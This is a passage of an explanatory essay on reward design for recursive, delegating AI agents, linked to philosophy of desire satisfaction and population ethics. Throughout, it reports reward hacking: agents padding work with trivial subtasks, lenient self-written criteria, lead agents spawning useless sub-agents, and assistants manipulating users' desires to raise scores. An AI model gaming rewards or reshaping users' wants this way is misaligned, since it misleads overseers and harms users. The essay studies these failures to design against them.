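Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus on only one of their three main benchmarks, Oolong-Real, where an agent answers questions about very long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games. They set λ to 0.4 there to help training get started. They set it to zero on DeepDive, which requires long chains of web searches, and on TextCraft-Synth. They explain that the untrained model already delegated well enough on TextCraft-Synth to solve at least a few tasks.

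| Benchmark | λ | Single agent | Recursive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, small context window | 0 | 24% | 95% |
| TextCraft-Synth, large context window | 0 | 73% | 96% |
| DeepDive | 0 | 24% | 40% |
| Oolong-Real (average score out of 1) | 0.4 | 0.203 | 0.320 |

Agents can therefore learn to delegate well without a reward for their subagents' success. The DeepDive result is the least certain, because it comes from only 50 test questions. On Oolong-Real, the recursive agents took 61.5 steps per question and the single agent took 7.1. The recursive agents read the transcripts in pieces, while the single agent mostly searched for keywords, so the extra steps aren't a sign of padding. Gandhi and colleagues tested different bonuses only on TextCraft-Synth, so it is unclear how much the bonus helped on Oolong-Real.

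Even with λ at zero, children earn reward for completing their own subtasks. This creates a subtle difference between the objective that Gandhi and colleagues write down and the way they train. The objective averages the expected reward at each depth of the tree, and the model chooses the deeper tasks, so a model that maximised this objective would write easy subtasks. If the root succeeds half the time, a tree with two levels averages 0.5 when the children's tasks are just as hard as the root's, and 0.75 when they are trivial.

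The training rule removes most of this incentive because it credits each agent only with its own reward. When λ is zero, a child's success reinforces the child's actions but not its parent's decision to create it. A parent would have a reason to create children with easy subtasks only if it cared about its copies' reward.

The rule also gives every depth of the tree the same total weight. If a batch contains 10 root agents and 90 children, each root counts nine times as much as each child, so the children don't dominate training just because there are more of them. In a comparison on TextCraft-Synth, this weighting raised the success rate from 75 to 89 percent.

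### Criteria written before the subtask runs

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (October 2026), Lyu, Li and colleagues object that *Recursive Agent Optimization* rewards agents for completing subtasks whether or not they were the right subtasks to create. Checking every subtask also requires many calls to a program or a judge model. Their method trains one model to divide tasks, carry them out and judge the results, with a separate reward for each skill.

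Before a child starts, its parent writes a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. For a bug fix, it could give 0.7 to "the failing test now passes" and 0.3 to "no other test breaks". Nobody can change the list after that, so the parent can't adjust the criteria to fit what the child did. When the child finishes, another instance of the model decides whether the child completed the subtask. If it did, this instance scores each criterion from 0 to 1 and the child earns the weighted total; otherwise the child earns 0.

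As with a frozen goal list, the parent could still write easy criteria at the start. Lyu and colleagues therefore train the writing of criteria separately. They copy the state of the environment at the moment of delegation and collect eight attempts at the same subtask. A program or an outside judge model marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For every pair in which attempt i succeeded and attempt j failed, the criteria receive a penalty of

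max(0, δ − sᵢ + sⱼ)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores that the criteria gave the two attempts, and δ is the margin by which the success should win. Suppose δ is 0.2. Criteria that score the success at 0.9 and the failure at 0.4 receive no penalty. Lenient criteria that give both attempts a full score receive a penalty of 0.2, and criteria that reverse the first two scores receive 0.7.

Lyu and colleagues chose this ranking loss over the reward for the root task because the same network writes the criteria and does the work. If both skills were trained on the same reward, the network might learn to give itself higher scores without doing better work.

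The ranking loss removes the incentive to write lenient criteria, but it doesn't discourage trivial subtasks. All eight attempts at listing files would succeed, so there would be no pairs to compare and training would skip the group. The criteria could perfectly describe a successful file listing even if the listing didn't help the user.

### Credit for a share of the end tasks

The third reward is meant to encourage useful delegation. When the root task succeeds, each act of delegation earns the share of the tree's end tasks that lie beneath it:

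R × (end tasks beneath this delegation)/(end tasks in the whole tree)

R is the result of the root task. If the root task fails, no delegation earns any reward, so an agent can't abandon its assignment and still collect reward for easy subtasks. Lyu and colleagues expect a trivial delegation to earn almost nothing because it covers so little of the tree.

An agent can still change the shares by creating more end tasks, since all of them count equally. The table shows three ways to complete the same three repairs.

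| How the agents divide the job | Credit for each delegation |
|---|---|
| The root delegates the repairs to three children | 0.33 for each |
| The same, but one child also creates ten trivial end tasks | 0.83 for the delegation to that child, 0.08 for each of the other 12 |
| The root passes the whole job to one child, which passes it to another | 1 for each |

In the second row, padding more than doubles the credit for one of the root's three delegations and reduces the credit for the other two. But training reinforces a delegation only if its credit is above the average for other attempts at the same task. If that average is 0.33, the credit for each of the ten trivial delegations is well below it, so training discourages them, even though it encourages the delegation that led to them.

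Passing on the whole job works better because every delegation in the chain earns full credit, even though no agent has divided the work. The rule resembles the step reward from *RL Tango*, under which a model put its whole solution into one step. Lyu and colleagues limited the tree to three levels of delegation, which keeps such chains short. They acknowledge that counting all end tasks equally is a limitation, but they don't test whether agents learn to exploit it.

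### Gains from better criteria

Lyu and colleagues compared their method with *Recursive Agent Optimization* on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a set of cooking tasks in which agents share ingredients, tools and rooms. Both methods trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for the same number of updates. The table gives average success rates over three runs. The TextCraft-Synth figures are lower than those of Gandhi and colleagues partly because Lyu and colleagues' version includes a fourth, much harder level.

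| Training method | TextCraft-Synth (%) | TextWorld-Sync (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Recursive Agent Optimization* | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| The same, with end-task credit | 68.9 | 51.3 |
| The same, with training in writing criteria | 72.5 | 45.6 |
| Scores from untrained criteria | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| Scores from trained criteria | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Scores from trained criteria, with end-task credit | 74.3 | 65.1 |

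Most of the improvement came from scoring subtasks with trained criteria. Training the model to write criteria without using them to score its work lowered its success on TextWorld-Sync. The quality of the criteria also mattered on TextCraft-Synth. Success fell from 72.3 to 67.8 percent when the model used one general list of criteria for every subtask instead of writing a new list for each. Adding a reward for criteria that spread the scores widely lowered success from 74.8 to 65.8 percent. Such criteria can earn the reward even if they rank failures above successes.

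The evidence for end-task credit is weaker. End-task credit made no useful difference on TextCraft-Synth, where subtasks are fairly independent. On TextWorld-Sync it raised the average by 4.8 points, but the full method's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Success rose from 5.4 to 22.9 percent on the hardest level but fell from 92.6 to 85.0 percent on medium tasks.

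The method also cut calls to the outside judge from about 148,000 to 36,000 on TextWorld-Sync, though training took nearly twice as long. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model that writes and applies its own criteria could still learn to game them. They tested only one small model in two artificial environments.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Designers can remove the direct incentive for agents to pad their work with easy subtasks by giving no reward for subtasks. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that research questions on the web. The whole team's reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

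When that reward is shared equally, however, a sub-agent that gives a misleading report still earns credit if the main agent answers correctly, and one that finds good evidence loses credit if the main agent ignores it. Wu and colleagues therefore use a judge model, which can see the correct answer, to label each report helpful, harmful or neutral. Training then never discourages the actions that produced a helpful report or reinforces those that produced a harmful one. Neutral reports receive the team's credit or blame unchanged. The labels affect only the sub-agents, so the main agent can't earn more by delegating tasks that lead to helpful reports.

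The next table compares versions of this training on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. The last column gives critical steps, measured as in Kimi K2.5, so a lower number means a shorter wait.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 403 |
| Final-answer reward, only the main agent learns | 70.4 | 422 |
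| Final-answer reward, shared equally | 71.0 | 323 |
| Final-answer reward, filtered by the labels | 73.5 | 244 |

Two of the three versions that rewarded only the final answer lowered accuracy, and the third raised it by one point. The third version's greater advantage was speed, although the reward did not depend on it. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduced the need for further searches, but they didn't measure this directly.

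The labels don't eliminate padding. A sub-agent that repeats earlier work gets a neutral label, so training still reinforces what it did whenever the team succeeds. Wu and colleagues divide the sub-agents' credit by their number to stop larger teams from having more influence on training. They also warn that redundant sub-agents can inflate a common measure of efficiency, the total number of steps divided by the critical steps. In the earlier example with three sub-agents, adding 50 one-step sub-agents raises this ratio from 2.9 to 5.3 without speeding up the work.

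The number of sub-agents can affect training even when it doesn't affect the reward. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent in a team the same credit, based mainly on whether the final answer is correct. If training added up the contributions of all agents, a successful team of 20 would influence the model ten times as much as an equally successful team of two. Xu and colleagues describe a common failure in which the lead agent keeps creating sub-agents without improving the answer. They reduce it by averaging the agents' contributions within each team, but give no figures for how often it happens.

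With this correction, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.0 percent on a benchmark of broad searches, compared with 28.1 percent for a single agent of the same size. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) reports a similar success with Conductor, a small orchestrator that earned reward only for correct final answers. Conductor learned to direct a fixed group of stronger models well enough that together they outperformed any one of them alone.

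Rewarding only the root task can still slow learning. In another test by Gandhi and colleagues, agents succeeded on 79 percent of TextCraft-Synth tasks when they all received the root's reward, compared with 89 percent when each was rewarded for its own task. Rewarding the child that completes a subtask, but not the parent that wrote it, can keep that advantage without giving parents a direct reason to write easy subtasks. This works best if the model already delegates somewhat. Kimi Team needed an extra reward to get their orchestrator to delegate at all, and any such reward creates some incentive to add unnecessary subtasks until the reward fades.

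## The same sums in the ethics of creating desires and people

Philosophers have long argued about a similar way of raising a sum. If a person's life goes better the more desires they satisfy, somebody could improve it by giving them new desires that are easy to satisfy, much as the assistant raises its score by listing files. The best-known case against theories that add up satisfied desires in this way comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984), an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*.

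In Parfit's case, somebody injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire would become very painful if unsatisfied for an hour, but you always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you did before.

Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds a positive number for each satisfied desire and subtracts one for each frustrated desire, with larger numbers for stronger desires. Suppose an injection addicts you to a drug, and each morning you satisfy a desire for it with a strength of 10. Your frustrated wish not to be an addict subtracts 2 a day. Your total rises by 8 a day, or 2,920 a year, so a summative theory implies that the injection was good for you. Parfit thinks this is implausible.

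A summative theory could ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit shows that this fails when someone is in great pain. They want the pain to stop, but they would prefer not to have that desire, because a state they didn't mind would not be painful. If the theory ignored that desire, it would imply that great pain could not be bad for them.

He prefers global theories, which count only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and you already considered the morning injections when you formed that preference, so they don't count again. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a reward for the whole job with no points for individual steps.

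### Doubts about the addiction case

Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* defends summative theories by questioning whether Parfit's injection case is possible. In this case, you want the injection each morning, know that you are getting it and still want it while it happens, but you feel no pleasure. Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it. On that view, the injections must be pleasant.

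If the drug is pleasant and harmless, it resembles morning coffee. Someone who introduces a friend to coffee has probably done them a small favour, even if the friend now craves it every day. Heathwood suspects that the word "addiction" makes readers assume some further harm. You would still wish you weren't addicted, but he compares you to someone with a severe religious upbringing who disapproves of their own innocent pleasures.

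Global theories also have problems. Heathwood points out that you could consider a single injection as a whole too, so it is unclear why your desire for it isn't global. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and may prefer to remain one only because he has no idea what life outside the monastery is like.

*Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich 2023) gives an example that involves no drugs or cravings and is much closer to padding. Gertrude turns 80 and forms a desire to live to more than 70, then desires to live to more than 65, 60 and 55. She feels no gratitude or pleasure about any of them. It seems absurd that her life improves with each new desire, but several ways of adding up desires imply that it does.

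Let D be the strength of a desire and S the degree to which it is satisfied, from 0 to 1. If Gertrude began with ten desires of strength 1, six of them satisfied, the four new ones have these effects:

| Rule | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of D × S | 6 | 10 |
| Proportion | Sum of D × S, divided by the sum of D | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Difference | Sum of D × S, minus the sum of D × (1 − S) | 2 | 6 |

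A global theory doesn't help, because a desire to live past a certain age is about one's whole life. It is also hard to exclude desires that are already satisfied. Hemmerich imagines Dorothy, who forms a strong desire to live past 50. Under that exclusion, the desire counts if she forms it one second before her fiftieth birthday but not if she forms it one second after. The theory would have to explain why that second makes a difference to what is good for her.

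The theory could also exclude desires that will almost certainly be satisfied without anyone trying, but then the same desire could count in one situation and not in another. Suppose Eve wants to see her friend Florence. Her desire counts if they arrange to have coffee, but not if they are unknowingly sitting in the same train carriage and will almost certainly meet when they get off.

ArgGYM draws the same kind of line by giving no credit for goals that already held at the start. Designers can accept an arbitrary line more easily than philosophers can, since they only need it to remove a bad incentive. But they do have to worry about timing. If an agent knew that a scheduled program would create a file at noon, it could add "the file exists" to its list of goals at 11:59 and get credit without doing anything.

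### Five ways to value a changing population

The same question arises for whole lives. Population axiology is the study of which populations are better than others, including when they differ in size. Let x₁ to xₙ be the lifetime welfare of n people, where a life with welfare above 0 is worth living and one with welfare below 0 is not. Five views in population axiology closely match the scoring rules for goal lists.

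| View | Value of an outcome | Matching scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Plain sum |
| Average | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n | Division by the number of subgoals |
| Critical-level | (x₁ − c) + (x₂ − c) + … + (xₙ − c) | Creation fee |
| Anti-frustrationist | Minus the total strength of all frustrated preferences | Cap that allows only losses |
| Existence-based | Sum of x over people who exist whatever we choose | Frozen list |

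One example illustrates the main objection to each. A thousand people already have excellent lives, each with satisfied preferences of total strength 101 and frustrated ones of total strength 1, for a welfare of 100. We could add 10,000 people with mildly good lives, each with satisfied preferences of total strength 7 and frustrated ones of total strength 2, for a welfare of 5. Or we could add 100 people with miserable lives, each with no satisfied preferences and frustrated ones of total strength 100, for a welfare of −100. Neither addition affects anyone else, and the critical level c is 10.

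| View | Add nobody | Add 10,000 mildly good lives | Add 100 miserable lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 150,000 | 90,000 |
| Average | 100 | 13.6 | 81.8 |
| Critical-level | 90,000 | 40,000 | 79,000 |
| Anti-frustrationist | −1,000 | −21,000 | −11,000 |
| Existence-based | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Only the total view ranks the mildly good lives above the miserable ones. Three other views rank the miserable lives higher, and the existence-based view ranks all three outcomes as equally good.

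### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view has a different problem. It ranks two million people at a welfare of 0.1 above the thousand people with excellent lives, because the two million have a total welfare of 200,000. More generally, it implies that for any population with very good lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

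*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) describes a worse result, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A population with a thousand people suffering terribly at −100 and three million at 0.1 also totals 200,000, so the total view again ranks it above the thousand excellent lives. Under the total view, enough tiny benefits can outweigh any amount of misery, just as enough file listings can outweigh any number of failed repairs in an agent's score.

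Parfit gives a version within a single life. On a summative theory, fifty wonderful years are worse for you than a long enough life with a few small pleasures each day. Heathwood replies that a life twice as long and 95 percent as good at each moment seems better than the original fifty years. Doubling its length again, with another 5 percent loss of quality, seems better still. After 90 steps, each day is less than 1 percent as good as in the original life. If each life is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first.

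Some philosophers escape this argument by denying that "better than" is transitive. On their view, A could be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Heathwood keeps transitivity and accepts the conclusion. He cites J. M. E. McTaggart, who suggested decades before Parfit that people find this conclusion repugnant because they cannot properly imagine such long lives and care too little about the distant future.

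Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, defend the total view differently. They argue that no plausible rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, so it cannot be a reason to reject the total view in particular. Neither defence justifies padding a goal list. If a user doesn't want file listings, a million of them have zero total value, and the agent's score is wrong.

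### Averages and critical levels

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because adding people doesn't by itself raise an average. But adding good lives can lower the average more than adding a few terrible ones. Arrhenius (2009) discusses this as the sadistic conclusion. In the example, 10,000 mildly good lives reduce the average from 100 to 13.6, while 100 miserable ones reduce it only to 81.8.

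The average also gives strange results for desires within one life. Hemmerich describes Anna, whose depression has left her with a single desire, to lie in bed all day. She satisfies it, so her average is 1, the highest possible. The assistant gets the same score by completing a list whose only subgoal is a file listing.

One reply is to count both the average and the number of people. *Population Ethics* calls such theories variable value theories. They behave like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large. For example, we could multiply the average by

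nN/(n + N)

where N is a constant, say 100,000. In the example, adding the mildly good lives then raises the value from about 99,000 to 135,000, while adding the miserable lives lowers it to 89,000. Any number of people at 0.1 would be worth less than 10,000, so this formula also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But if the population is already much larger than 100,000, the formula behaves like an average and the sadistic conclusion returns.

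Critical-level views subtract the same amount, c, for every person. For people who exist in every outcome, the subtraction doesn't affect the comparison, so the view works like a creation fee of c for each added person. The higher c is, the wider the range of lives worth living that make the outcome worse when added. If c is 10, each mildly good life in the example counts as −5, so adding 10,000 of them is worse than adding 100 miserable lives.

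Parfit (2016) notes that these views still imply a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion. With c at 10, a million people at 10.1 are worth 100,000, more than the 90,000 for the thousand excellent lives. A defender can reply that this result is less repugnant because a life at 10.1 is clearly worth living. This is reasonable, but raising c to make the result more acceptable also makes the view treat more good lives as bad.

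Some philosophers use a critical range to reduce this problem. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10, and one outcome is better than another only if it has a higher value at every critical level c in the range. Adding the mildly good lives has a higher value than adding the miserable ones when c is 0, but a lower value when c is 10. This approach therefore avoids ranking the miserable lives above the mildly good ones, but it doesn't rank the mildly good lives higher either.

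### Desires that can lose but not gain

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues for anti-frustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference at all. In one of his examples, Kate takes a pill that makes her want a particular tree in Sydney to be red, and somebody paints that tree red. It seems doubtful that this does her any good.

On this view, creating a desire puts a debt in a ledger, and satisfying it cancels the debt. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, points out that this explains why creating a satisfied desire does no good, but satisfying a desire somebody already has does help them.

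But the view is extremely pessimistic. It implies that someone with ten thousand satisfied desires and one slightly frustrated desire would have been better off never existing. Peter Singer suggested adding a fixed amount, L, to each life so that a little frustration wouldn't make it bad overall, but he conceded that this seems ad hoc. Fehige accepts the pessimistic conclusion.

Under anti-frustrationism, removing a desire can also be as good as satisfying it. Hemmerich imagines Beth, a prisoner who strongly desires to be free. She could probably escape through a tunnel, or she could take a pill that is certain to remove the desire. Her other frustrations would be about the same either way. This view implies that the pill is better for her, because the escape might fail.

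A score that allows only losses has the same weakness when the agent chooses its own list, because the agent cannot lose points on an empty list. Hemmerich thinks desire theories face a general dilemma. If new satisfied desires add value, Gertrude can improve her life by forming trivial ones. If they don't, there seems to be no way to make Anna better off, since her only desire is already satisfied.

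### Counting only those who exist anyway

Existence-based views follow Jan Narveson's slogan that we should be "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Brian Barry suggested the same attitude to desires, and Dietz calls theories of this kind reactive. Existence-based views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion because they give extra people no weight, just as a frozen goal list gives an agent no points for adding easy subgoals.

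Taken literally, these views also give no weight to extra people who suffer. If creating the 100 miserable lives gave the existing thousand people even a tiny benefit, they would recommend it. The usual reply is an asymmetry that counts a created life if it is bad but not if it is good. In the example, adding the miserable lives would then lower the value to 90,000. But on the simplest version of this asymmetry, creating 10,000 people with wonderful lives would be wrong if it also meant creating one person whose life was slightly below 0.

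The view also has trouble when every option creates somebody. Suppose a couple can have a child now with a welfare of 50, or wait and have a different child with a welfare of 80. Each child would exist under only one of the options, so the view gives the couple no reason to wait.

Dietz raises a similar problem about desires and death. A newborn or a carefree teenager may have no significant desires about the distant future. If only existing desires count, a long and happy life would hardly benefit them, because most of the desires it satisfied would be new. A frozen list has the same problem when the assistant discovers a second fault that the user would certainly want fixed.

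### What Arrhenius's theorems rule out

Each view fails somewhere. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that some failure is unavoidable, because impossibility theorems show that no population axiology can satisfy certain sets of intuitively compelling conditions. Arrhenius proves one of the strongest of these theorems, which uses five conditions. The next table restates the conditions informally, with an equivalent of each for goal lists.

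| Condition | For people | For a goal list |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better | If every subgoal goes equally well, and better than any subgoal on another list of the same length, the first list scores higher |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Raising enough people from very low to very high welfare can make up for a slight loss to one person | Enough large improvements can make up for a slight loss on one subgoal |
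| Non-Elitism | A slight loss to one well-off person can be worthwhile if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level | A slight loss on the most successful subgoal can be worthwhile if enough others catch up |
| Weak Non-Sadism | Adding some number of people with negative welfare is never better than adding any number of people with positive welfare | Adding some number of harmful failures is never better than adding any number of successes |
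| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living | Adding some number of important successes is at least as good as adding certain serious failures and any number of trivial successes |

No way of ranking populations satisfies all five conditions, including any that nobody has invented yet. The theorem doesn't show which condition is wrong. It also doesn't assume that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Even someone who accepts that conclusion may want to reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which Weak Quality Addition rules out.

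Arrhenius shows that the total view violates Weak Quality Addition. The average and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism, because adding enough mildly good lives can be worse than adding a fixed amount of misery, however large. Existence-based views violate Egalitarian Dominance when the populations being compared share no members. Scoring by the worst item violates General Non-Extreme Priority, because no gain elsewhere can make up for a slight loss on that item.

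One way to avoid the problem is to deny that a finite series of slight steps connects terrible lives to excellent ones. Some kinds of welfare could then have absolute priority over others, however many people were involved. Simon Knutsson instead rejects a trade-off that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume. He thinks it would be immoral to make people who already have good lives even better off if someone else would suffer as a result, so he doesn't want a theory that recommends this.

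### Which conditions a designer can give up

The theorem applies to a goal list only if the designer wants all five conditions, and for most jobs there is no reason to want them all. Weak Quality Addition carries over to goal lists most directly, because it prevents an agent from making up for serious failures with a huge number of trivial successes. A plain sum violates this condition, but a designer can keep it and give up another.

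Weak Non-Sadism is easy to give up here. With a creation fee of 1.1, each file listing loses 0.1 points and each failed attempt at a useful test loses 1.1, so a hundred listings score worse than one failed attempt. Ranking people this way would be monstrous, but this ranking is sensible because the listings waste ten hours and the test might have helped.

The designer could also give up Non-Elitism by comparing two attempts first by the number of faults fixed, and counting created subgoals only to break ties. No number of file listings could then replace a repair, so the assistant would attempt all three repairs and, at worst, list files in the spare hour. If we ranked people this way, one person just above some threshold could matter more than millions just below it.

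A designer may even want to reject General Non-Extreme Priority for some items. If the assistant could leak the user's passwords, no number of completed repairs should make up for a slightly larger leak.

A designer can make these choices because a subgoal on a machine's list need not have moral standing. Refusing to count a file listing wrongs no one, whereas refusing to count a person's happiness because they did not exist yesterday requires a justification. The drawback for the designer is practical, since the agent may lose partial credit that would have helped it learn.

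This doesn't settle whether an AI system could have welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single account of well-being might cover AI as well as people and animals. But a goal on a scoring list isn't a desire just because achieving it earns points. A designer worried about the system's welfare would need to know what, if anything, the system wanted, and the list doesn't show that.

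### When an assistant can change what people want

The designer can't dismiss created goals so easily when they are a person's own desires. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that the common practice of training AI systems to satisfy a user's preferences assumes those preferences don't change. When they do, it is unclear which ones the system should satisfy.

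*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models this problem by letting an AI's actions change the reward function that represents what a person wants. The paper shows that training methods that assume static preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing users in ways they may not want.

Suppose the assistant persuades the user to want a list of files every morning. If its score counts all of the user's satisfied desires, this raises the score as much as padding its own list would. But the user does now want the files. Dietz makes this point with the example of someone hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Giving them the book now does them good, even if the hypnosis didn't. A bystander who knew the hypnosis was coming could also help by ordering the book in advance.

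Never counting created desires would therefore leave the user's present wishes unmet, but always counting them rewards the assistant for creating them. Discounting only desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis, doesn't solve the problem. The hypnotised person still benefits from the book, and the assistant could still raise its score by honestly interesting the user in hundreds of things that are easy to provide.

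In an extreme case from Heathwood, a billionaire offers you a new city, friends and career that don't appeal to you now, along with a drug that would gradually make you want them. Suppose your present life satisfies 70 percent of your desires, and the new one would satisfy 95 percent of the desires you would have there. If we judge each life by the desires you would have while living it, the new life is better. Heathwood accepts this, although he wouldn't take the offer and doesn't think refusing would be irrational. An assistant built to maximise this kind of well-being would have a reason to change your life and desires in this way.

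Judging both lives by the desires you actually have leads to a different problem. Your present desires favour staying, but if you go, you will have desires that favour having gone. Similarly, a developer who asked users afterwards whether they approved of an assistant's influence could get a favourable answer either way.

Counting only the user's present desires removes the incentive to create new ones, but the assistant might then refuse to save money the user will want later but doesn't care about now. Asking what the user would want after careful reflection doesn't settle the matter either. Dietz notes that the user's present self might reject the new desires on reflection, while the future self who had them might endorse them.

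Dietz also considers the view that a desire doesn't count for an agent whose present choice determines whether the desire will exist, but does count for everyone else, and for that agent once the desire exists. When deciding whether to create a desire in the user, the assistant would then get no credit for satisfying it later. Once the user had the desire, the assistant would have a reason to satisfy it.

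This view is awkward as a theory of well-being, because how well someone's life is going would depend on who was judging it and when, and a bystander would still have to regard the creation of the desire as a benefit. It also has a loophole as a scoring rule. The assistant can persuade the user on Monday to want file listings, then earn points on Tuesday for providing them, because by then the desire exists whatever the assistant does. If training gives Monday's action credit for Tuesday's points, the assistant still learns to persuade the user to want file listings.

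Training each step only on its own immediate reward, as MONA does, would close this gap as long as the approver didn't reward the persuasion itself. But an assistant that talks to someone every day may influence many of their desires without trying to, and excluding all of those desires could leave it with little to work towards. Carroll and colleagues also find that limiting how far ahead a system optimises may only partly reduce unwanted influence. They compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and conclude that each one either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

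Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should follow standards suited to its role instead of using preferences as the target. The people affected by the assistant would negotiate and agree on these standards. Such a standard could forbid the assistant from cultivating desires merely because they are easy to satisfy, while still allowing it to recommend a book or teach a skill. Somebody would still have to judge which of these the assistant was doing in a particular case, much as an approver has to tell a useful subgoal from padding.
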